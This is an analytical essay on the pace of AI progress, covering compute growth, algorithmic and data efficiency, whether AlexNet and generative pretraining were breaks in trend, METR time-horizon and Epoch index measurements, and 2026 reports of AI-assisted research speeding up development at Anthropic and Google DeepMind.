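In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems. They found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 300,000-fold in total. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123 systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
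| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022 | Ordinary | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Very large | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

Sevilla and colleagues think the 2018 estimate was too high because it came from fitting one line to a small sample that mixed ordinary and very large systems. The very large ones, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, used 10 to 100 times more compute than other systems of their time. This third era is the least certain of the three, because the researchers first picked its systems by eye and the record for the most compute grew about as fast before September 2015 as after.

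Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year (quoted in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). At that rate it doubles about every six months, which is close to the pace of the early 2010s.

Before 2010, compute grew about as fast as chips improved. After that it grew 4.3-fold a year, and chips that double in performance every two years would account for only 1.4-fold of this growth. Most of the rest came from using more chips for longer, so the growth came more from spending than from better hardware.

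Training compute began growing faster around 2010 to 2012. The pre-2010 trend would have reached roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ operations by late 2012. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷, about 800 times as much, an increase that would have taken 17 years at the old rate. But other systems of those years were also well above the old trend, and AlexNet was at most about six times above the new one. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump, and their results barely changed when they moved the start of the new trend from 2010 to 2012. Their data therefore can't show whether faster growth in compute helped to produce AlexNet or whether AlexNet led people to buy more chips, though both are likely.

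Nothing comparable happened in AI as a whole between 2018 and 2020. The compute of the largest systems took more than two years to double in that period, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the number of weights in language models began doubling every four to eight months at some point between 2016 and 2018, compared with every 18 to 24 months for AI systems in general. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a sharp rise in compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate.

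Between June 2018 and May 2020, language models caught up with the existing trend in computing for very large systems. In June 2018 that trend was at about 4 × 10²² operations, some 500 times more than GPT-1 used. By May 2020 it had reached about 2 × 10²³, and GPT-3 was slightly above it.

### How fast methods improved

Researchers usually measure progress in method by how much less compute a newer method needs than an older one to reach the same result.

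For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known image networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and needed half as much computing for each pass. The number of operations required had halved about every 16 months, while chips improved about 11-fold over the whole period. The reduction in operations came in five steps, and the largest was the 4.3-fold saving from GoogLeNet in 2014.

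The figure depends partly on incidental choices, such as how long AlexNet was trained. Its accuracy hardly improved in the last third of training. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred image networks. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The choice of target accuracy may partly explain why this differs from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. With enough compute, an old network can reach an easy target, but it may never reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the choice could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

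They also divided the credit for better accuracy between method, compute and data. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are added, so they averaged over every possible order. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 design, better methods accounted for 65% of the improvement and more compute for 35%. For a later, much larger network, methods and compute each accounted for about 44%, and more photographs for the other 12%. Better methods therefore contributed at least as much as more compute to the steep fall in errors after 2012.

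Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the perplexity of 231 language models on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank to estimate how quickly methods improved. They found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They estimated a total reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though no pair of models in their data shows a reduction of even 10,000-fold.

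They estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, with a range of 3 to 46. This is a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Hernandez and Brown had found a much larger effect on one translation test, where a transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network with 61 times less compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for a speed-up by estimating the rate of algorithmic progress separately before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every one of these dates, but the difference was large only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a dramatic speed-up, and they warned that their test could easily miss a smaller one. If the change in 2017 was real, its timing fits the transformer (2017) better than GPT-1 (2018).

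All these numbers are uncertain. The estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Most of the statistical models assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the 2024 language study's figure.

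A writer at Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, including gains from better data. At that rate, methods should have improved a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. But Epoch AI points out that the two models have quite similar designs. The two main explanations are that some methods save more compute as models grow, and that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

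### Methods that save more at larger scale

Suppose the loss falls as C^(−0.04) with an old method and as C^(−0.05) with a new one. C is training compute, in units chosen so that the two methods do equally well when C is 1. The old method can match the new one only with a larger amount of compute, X:

X^(−0.04) = C^(−0.05), so X = C^1.25

The new method therefore reduces the compute requirement by a factor of X ÷ C, or C^0.25, which grows with scale.

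| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10-fold |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100-fold |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 1,000-fold |

A new method can give only a modest gain when researchers first try it with little compute, then become indispensable years later to someone with a hundred million times more, even if nobody has improved the method.

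Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in language models by training transformers and LSTMs, the main kind of recurrent network before the transformer, at a range of sizes on the same web text. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, the loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage, measured as the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute a transformer needs for the same loss, by about 2.4.

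In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending the curves, the researchers estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage, even for transformers that followed OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size.

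Most other changes mattered much less. The researchers rebuilt a transformer with the methods of about 2017, and its loss fell with an exponent of 0.089, almost as steeply as a modern transformer's. Small improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold saving on small models, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold saving.

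By this estimate, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 3,360-fold: 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from DeepMind's 2022 correction to the 2020 scaling law, and 2.6-fold from everything else. The transformer and DeepMind's correction account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, but their gains depend on using large amounts of computing. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only about 20-fold over the whole period.

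That leaves part of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate unexplained, and the extrapolation is very long. The figures for 2023 come from extending the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. None of the networks had more than 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, partly because an earlier study of speech models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found a steeper improvement with transformers.

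Some of the remaining improvements may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimated it at sevenfold for 10²² operations and the other at twentyfold for 10²⁰.

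This kind of invention can go unnoticed for years. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, and it seemed to offer little. Developers of much larger models, including Google's PaLM, later adopted it.

Scale dependence also means that measured algorithmic progress can rise smoothly without any new inventions. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only made the transformers larger. A researcher who compared each year's model with an LSTM would report rapid algorithmic progress every year, even though nobody had invented anything since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in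 their own projections, where a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models showed algorithmic progress of about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but none when compared with ordinary transformers.

One large invention can produce steady gains in efficiency if its value grows with compute and compute grows steadily. The record may therefore look smooth even if nearly all of the progress came from one paper in 2017. This weakens one argument for counting no breaks, which is that the steady gains came mostly from many small changes, as Genewein and colleagues held.

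Byrnes estimated that the remaining gains from better learning methods since 2018 were probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He wrote that he had no experience training language models, and his figure is partly a guess about methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested.

### How much came from better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data explains much of the progress people credit to algorithms. He compares Llama 2, an open model from 2023, with the newer Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which closely resemble what benchmarks test. He suspects that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on a test of obscure forum posts from 2008, but no such benchmark exists. Morris similarly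 argues that each AI breakthrough came from a new source of data, but Millidge is mostly explaining the progress between breakthroughs.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a later open model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different texts are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

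Multiplying these gives a 44-fold saving, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han report suggests that the newest data and recipe together saved only about 15-fold. Either the two kinds of improvement overlap considerably or the estimates are noisy. Results from small models may also overstate the value of clean data, because small models can absorb only a limited amount, while a large model can learn from a bigger and messier collection. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute.

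Byrnes made a rough calculation from nanochat, a program for training small language models. In early 2026 it could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggested that this 600-fold fall in cost might come from a sixfold gain in hardware, fivefold in learning methods, 2.5-fold in engineering and eightfold in data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so the calculation shows only that his account is possible.

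Data may well be the largest source of improvement between GPT-2 and recent small models, but that is little evidence about Greenblatt's second break. The earliest recipe Patel and Han tested was GPT-2's, so all their models were pretrained transformers, and their experiment could not measure the value of pretraining or the transformer. Data contributed to the break mainly because there was a lot of it.

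### AlexNet and the hardware explanation

Graphics chips were essential to AlexNet, which needed hundreds of times more compute than the old trend would have supplied. Its rivals could buy the same chips, but they lacked a method that could turn more computing into more accuracy. The older methods did not improve sharply once researchers started using graphics chips, as they should have if hardware had been the main cause. At least one rival team was already using such a chip in 2011, yet the best result with hand-designed features was slightly worse in 2012 than the year before.

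Nobody knows exactly how much compute that method saved. Hernandez and Brown noted that their 44-fold figure starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems. They suggested that new abilities of this kind might represent a 100-fold saving or more, but that number is a guess. Perhaps no amount of compute would have been enough with hand-designed features.

The history closely resembles the worked example. Early convolutional networks did badly on large photographs. By 2012 researchers had added several improvements, but the central idea was the same, and computers had become powerful enough and labelled datasets large enough to show its advantage. Hardware explains the timing of the break, but a forecaster who plotted only chip speeds would not necessarily have predicted it, because chips improved steadily throughout and most image-recognition methods gained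 little from them. The forecaster would also have needed to know that neural networks were improving faster with scale than their rivals.

### Pretraining and the hardware explanation

More computing explains much more of the progress in the second candidate, generative pretraining. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed about 93% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models and more text, and 7% to better methods. Even when they started from a 2016 LSTM, so that the transformer itself counted as a better method, methods accounted for only about 11%.

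However, these shares understate the transformer's importance. In the worked example, a developer goes from the old method with 10⁴ units of compute to the new method with 10¹², and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.25. The new method gets 14% of the credit for this drop if it is added before the extra compute and 18% if it is added after, for an average of 16%. Without the new method, though, the developer would have needed a thousand times more compute to reach the same loss. A method can therefore get a small share of the credit even when developers could not have afforded the result without it.

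GPT-3 may be an example of this, because OpenAI's spending produced the sudden change but the transformer made that spending worthwhile. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a somewhat smaller compute budget, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as a transformer. If that ratio held for GPT-3, an equally good LSTM would have cost more than $1.7 billion instead of about $5 million. The true figure could be several times lower or higher, but hardly any company would have paid even a tenth of that for an unproven language model in 2020.

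The transformer's advantage probably also grew during those two years. Given the exponent for the older transformer design, the 3,800-fold increase in compute from GPT-1 to GPT-3 would have multiplied that advantage by about 15. Christiano could hardly see the transformer's effect on a graph of translation quality, while Wentworth thought it had started a new paradigm, and the growth in its advantage may reconcile these opinions. The transformer was one good improvement among several at the scale of 2017, but it had no practical substitute at the scale of 2020.

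None of these estimates covers what a user gains from generative pretraining itself, by starting from a pretrained model instead of training a new one for each task. They compare one language model with another, so they measure how much compute a developer needs to reach a given loss. The GPT-1 paper compared its model with and without pretraining, but that was one small model in 2018, and nobody has a series of such comparisons at increasing scale.

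The reply to Greenblatt is therefore about half right on both counts. Both breaks needed a large increase in compute, and the extra compute would not have achieved much with the older methods. The spending is the more surprising part of the second break. The method was already public in 2018, and that much compute per model was already normal for game-playing programs.

This kind of break becomes harder to avoid as compute grows. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily that researchers could hardly miss it. Forecasters can make some use of this by looking for the neglected methods that improve most steeply with scale. But published tests are often too small to show how steeply a method improves, and a method may need more money than anyone has yet been willing to spend on it.

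### Training old methods at modern scale

The most useful experiment would be to train LSTMs with far more compute than they normally get. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated algorithmic progress from their combined benchmark scale, but they had too few older models across a wide range of compute to test whether that progress depends on the amount of compute. Historical records will probably never supply the missing data, because nobody had a reason to spend millions of dollars on an old design after a better one appeared.

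A good version would train LSTMs and 2017-style transformers on the same text at every tenfold step from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations. The top of that range is about twelve times GPT-1's training compute, a small amount of computing for an AI company. If the exponents from the small experiments hold, the transformer's advantage should grow more than twentyfold over those four steps. If the LSTM's curve bends towards the transformer's, less of the credit belongs to the transformer and more to the later tweaks or better data. If the curves separate even faster, more of it belongs to the transformer.

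The researchers would have to tune the old method as carefully as the new one. Gundlach and colleagues cite a related cautionary case, in which researchers long believed that an older algorithm was much worse than the standard one for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. LSTMs have had little tuning at large scale, which may explain some of their apparent weakness.

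The equivalent test for AlexNet would be to train systems that use the best hand-designed features of 2011 with as much computing and as many labelled photographs as later networks had. If their error rates levelled off quickly, that would confirm that AlexNet's advantage lay in its method. If the error rates kept falling, even slowly, researchers could calculate how much compute AlexNet had saved.

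Both experiments should also score the models on ordinary tasks. The language experiment should test each design on them with and without pretraining, because reaching a given loss with less compute does not show whether a model can learn a new task from a few examples. If an LSTM with GPT-3's loss could do that, in-context learning was mainly a product of scale, and the real novelty was OpenAI's spending. Otherwise, the second break depended on the transformer in a way that no estimate of training efficiency has measured.

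## Other candidates, from machine translation to reasoning models

Greenblatt doesn't count several advances that people in the relevant fields called revolutions. Neural networks took over machine translation between 2014 and 2016, a program beat the world's best Go players, and another learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Each of these mattered mainly in one field. Reasoning models are harder to judge because they improved programming, the ability Greenblatt cares about most, and because most of the evidence about them is newer than his remark.

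### Translation, Go and proteins

Before 2014, the best translation programs divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in tables built from bilingual texts, and picked the most fluent combination. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a network that read an English sentence and wrote its French translation word by word. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. They beat a standard phrase-based program, which scored 33.3, but not the best older system, which scored 37.0. By 2016 Google had reached 41.2 with a group of neural networks.

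Those scores don't show a yearly trend, but figures that Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh presented in 2016 do, for English-to-German systems on one fixed test. The best score without neural networks rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 22.0 in 2015, or 0.85 points a year. A neural system scored 18.9 in 2015, and Edinburgh's neural system scored 24.7 in 2016, about two years ahead of the 2013–2015 trend. The older methods reached only 22.1 in 2016, which lowered their average gain since 2013 to 0.6 points a year. At that rate, the neural system was about four years ahead.

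This is the kind of crossover Christiano described, in which a new method starts out worse but improves faster. It was also an application of deep learning to another field, so anyone who counts AlexNet as a break has largely counted it already.

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 the following March. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gave it a rating of 3,140 Elo points, against 1,929 for the best rival program. Using the old pace of about 200 points a year from Christiano's calculation, AlphaGo was six years ahead. (His larger estimate, about ten years, was for its successor, AlphaGo Zero.)

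The researchers also tested AlphaGo on less hardware, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the lead came from computing.

| Graphics chips used during play | Elo rating | Years ahead of the best rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,181 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2,890 | 4.8 |
| 176 | 3,140 | 6.1 |

Running AlphaGo on a large cluster instead of one well-equipped machine added little more than a year to its lead, but running it on a single graphics chip would have removed most of that lead. Extra computing explains between a fifth and four-fifths of the jump, depending on how much hardware one would expect a Go program to have in 2015. These estimates exclude the computing DeepMind used for training. As with AlexNet, rivals could not have caught up just by buying the same chips, because their methods had no large networks to run on them.

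AlphaFold 2 made the largest jump of the three. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, researchers hold a contest, CASP, to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best median score stayed around 40 out of 100 or below until 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored a little under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Assuming progress of one point a year, which probably overstates the old pace, the two systems together were more than 40 years ahead of trend.

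That number is uncertain, because dividing by a rate close to zero can produce almost any answer, and the proteins differ from one contest to the next. The comparison with rivals in the same contest is more reliable. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold, less than the width of an atom, and 2.8 for the next best method. Extra computing explains little of this gap. DeepMind trained the system for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips, a modest amount for a leading laboratory in 2020.

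### Whether a jump in one field should count

AlphaFold 2 would easily count as a discontinuity for AI Impacts. Grace defined a discontinuity by its effect on "some technological metric", so a jump in protein structure prediction counts as one in that field. A drug company planning its research in 2019 should have wanted to know that the jump was coming.

Adding up such jumps gives a misleading rate for AI as a whole. Suppose researchers follow 100 separate measures, and each has a 1% chance of a large jump in any year. At least one measure will jump in about 63% of years, though each jumps only once a century on average. A forecaster who counted each jump as a break in AI would expect breaks in most years, which would be badly wrong for any particular ability.

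A jump in one field is better evidence about AI in general if the same method soon produces jumps elsewhere. AlexNet's method did so within a few years. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 relied on knowledge of their problems, such as the rules of Go or the evolutionary history of proteins, that did not carry over directly to other fields. The case for AlphaGo is a little stronger because it helped to show what deep networks could do with reinforcement learning, which later became central to language models. But that took about eight years, so someone who raised a forecast for programming ability in 2016 because of Go would have waited a long time to be proved right.

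### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Such a model writes out its working, which can include false starts and corrections. Developers train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the model gets a mathematics problem right in nine attempts out of a hundred, training makes it more likely to produce working like that in the nine correct attempts.

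OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, while GPT-4o, the company's leading general model at the time, scored 12%. Scores for o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each problem.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reasoning models improved mostly because they wrote out long working before answering. He compared the gain from the new training, when the model still answered briefly, with the further gain when the trained model wrote out long working. This matters for forecasts because a developer pays for training once but pays for long working on every question. If progress required ever more computing per answer, AI would eventually cost more than the people it was supposed to replace.

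Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had made a similar argument in January 2026 and partly withdrew it in July. He explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Redwood Research had looked at METR's tasks and found that when an AI completed a task successfully, the cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more than a few years earlier, mostly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

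Long reasoning may well have produced most of the first gains in mathematics, and the price of AI work relative to human work may still have stayed flat. A forecaster would have had reason to expect the gains to run out soon only if that relative price had been rising. Redwood Research's analysis isn't decisive, because it covers only one set of programming tasks. On those tasks, developers did not get the improvement simply by spending more per unit of work.

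### The trend in time horizon

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The usual figure is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them faster than a person would.

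In a forecast that Redwood Research published in August 2025, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He therefore thought progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate. But he noted that the 2025 figure could reflect a one-time jump from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, followed by a return to near the old pace. He expected a doubling about every 170 days over the next two years.

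METR has revised the trend twice since then. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
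| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, historical | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Greenblatt, forecast | 170 days | 4.4-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR in November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changing the tasks. In January, METR's new task set reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The original GPT-4's estimate fell by 35%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the other 26.

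By spring the best models were too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The margin of error had become wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

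### Checking the forecast of August 2025

Greenblatt expected models to reach two-week tasks around the start of 2028. That date follows from extrapolating from GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take just over five doublings, and at 170 days per doubling, that would happen in late December 2027.

In November 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, models would have reached this level in July 2027 at Greenblatt's rate. They reached it at least seven and a half months earlier, in 470 days instead of about 700, a third less time.

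That is at the threshold suggested earlier for a massive break, but the result depends on which test GPT-5's starting score comes from. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on METR's January task set. Starting there, the same forecast gives March 2027, and models beat it by about four months, or a fifth of the forecast period.

Cotra also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 she forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The November figure was already near the top of that range. She had set her median above what the long-run trend implied because she suspected that progress had sped up.

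The bump theory has done worse. If o3 had been a one-time jump and the horizon had gone back to doubling every 210 days, it would have grown from o3's two hours to about 14 hours by 20 November 2026. Growth to 40 hours implies a doubling every 135 days since o3 came out. This figure is imprecise because the task set changed, but for the bump theory to be right, that change would have to account for a nearly threefold difference.

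*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, gave another reason to expect the old pace to return. It argued that the faster rate would last only until reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing budgets, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. This may yet prove right, since developers can increase a small budget item tenfold much more easily than a large one. But METR's November figure shows no return to seven-month doublings so far.

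### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper. In April 2026, it tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, including a straight line, a line with a bend and several curves that steepen continuously. The researchers checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. A curve that overfits past data usually does badly on this test.

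On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't rule out other shapes. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models much for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a moderate speed-up.

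Epoch AI updated the index in September 2026. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The two lines make it possible to separate the jump from the change of slope:

- In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. That is about nine months of progress at the old rate.
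- By June 2026, the gap was about 18 points, or 2.9 years of old progress.

The steeper slope therefore contributed about three times as much as the initial jump. The total is similar to AlexNet's lead on the scale where that lead was smallest, and almost equal to the three-year threshold.

Two details weaken this result. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend had risen to 164.5. The gap was within the range Epoch AI expected, but progress had been a little slow that summer. The old trend is also short and may have been unusually flat. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 on the index and GPT-4 scored 126. If the best models of early 2022 were about as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading score rose by around 13 points in the year before GPT-4, nearly as fast as it has risen since reasoning models arrived. That would make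 2023 and 2024 a slow period between two faster ones.

The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration on its own index to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, and the acceleration on METR's measure to October 2024.

Gregory Lewis objected in August 2026 to treating these measures as independent confirmation of each other. He argued in *General capability* that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they are built to test, so the way people measure could have produced the acceleration on both. This seems at least partly right, because both measures draw heavily on programming tasks with checkable answers, and companies train their models on such tasks. But a scoring artefact would not explain why customers began to buy so much more AI programming help. Wiblin reported that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew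 at an annual rate of 700% in the first half of 2026.

### A second speed-up, at Anthropic

The newest evidence concerns a change that began about a year after reasoning models arrived. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a very large model from spring 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch AI's index that includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. According to Wiblin, Mythos brought about six months of progress in three months, but progress appeared to return to its old rate with the successor model two months later. He thought the simplest explanation was size, since people in the industry believed Mythos was about five times as large as earlier Claude models. If so, each new giant model will bring a jump, with ordinary progress in between.

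Later data made that explanation less convincing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traced how the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose during the autumn. It was at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the system card (the safety and capability report that comes with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

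METR investigated from inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period began in March 2024, so it included the first year of reasoning models. Globaia explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it covers newer unreleased models.

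At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about eleven months of extra progress. If that pace continued, the time left until a forecast date would shrink by almost half. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

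The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Twelve months is also a short time. Wiblin's reading of Mythos looked sensible in July but much weaker by November, and another two or three models could change the assessment again.

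Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. But in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

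These statements are compatible if AI's help has become one of the many advances needed to keep a trend going. Research problems get harder, so a laboratory may need to write code faster just to maintain its pace. This extends Greenblatt's argument about straight lines to AI's help. The explanation would fit Google DeepMind's index well and Anthropic's poorly. The two companies may be progressing at different rates, or their private indexes may measure different things, and nobody outside them can tell which.

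### New benchmarks and old mathematical problems

Some benchmark scores rose much faster in 2026 than any of these trends. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 thirteen months later.

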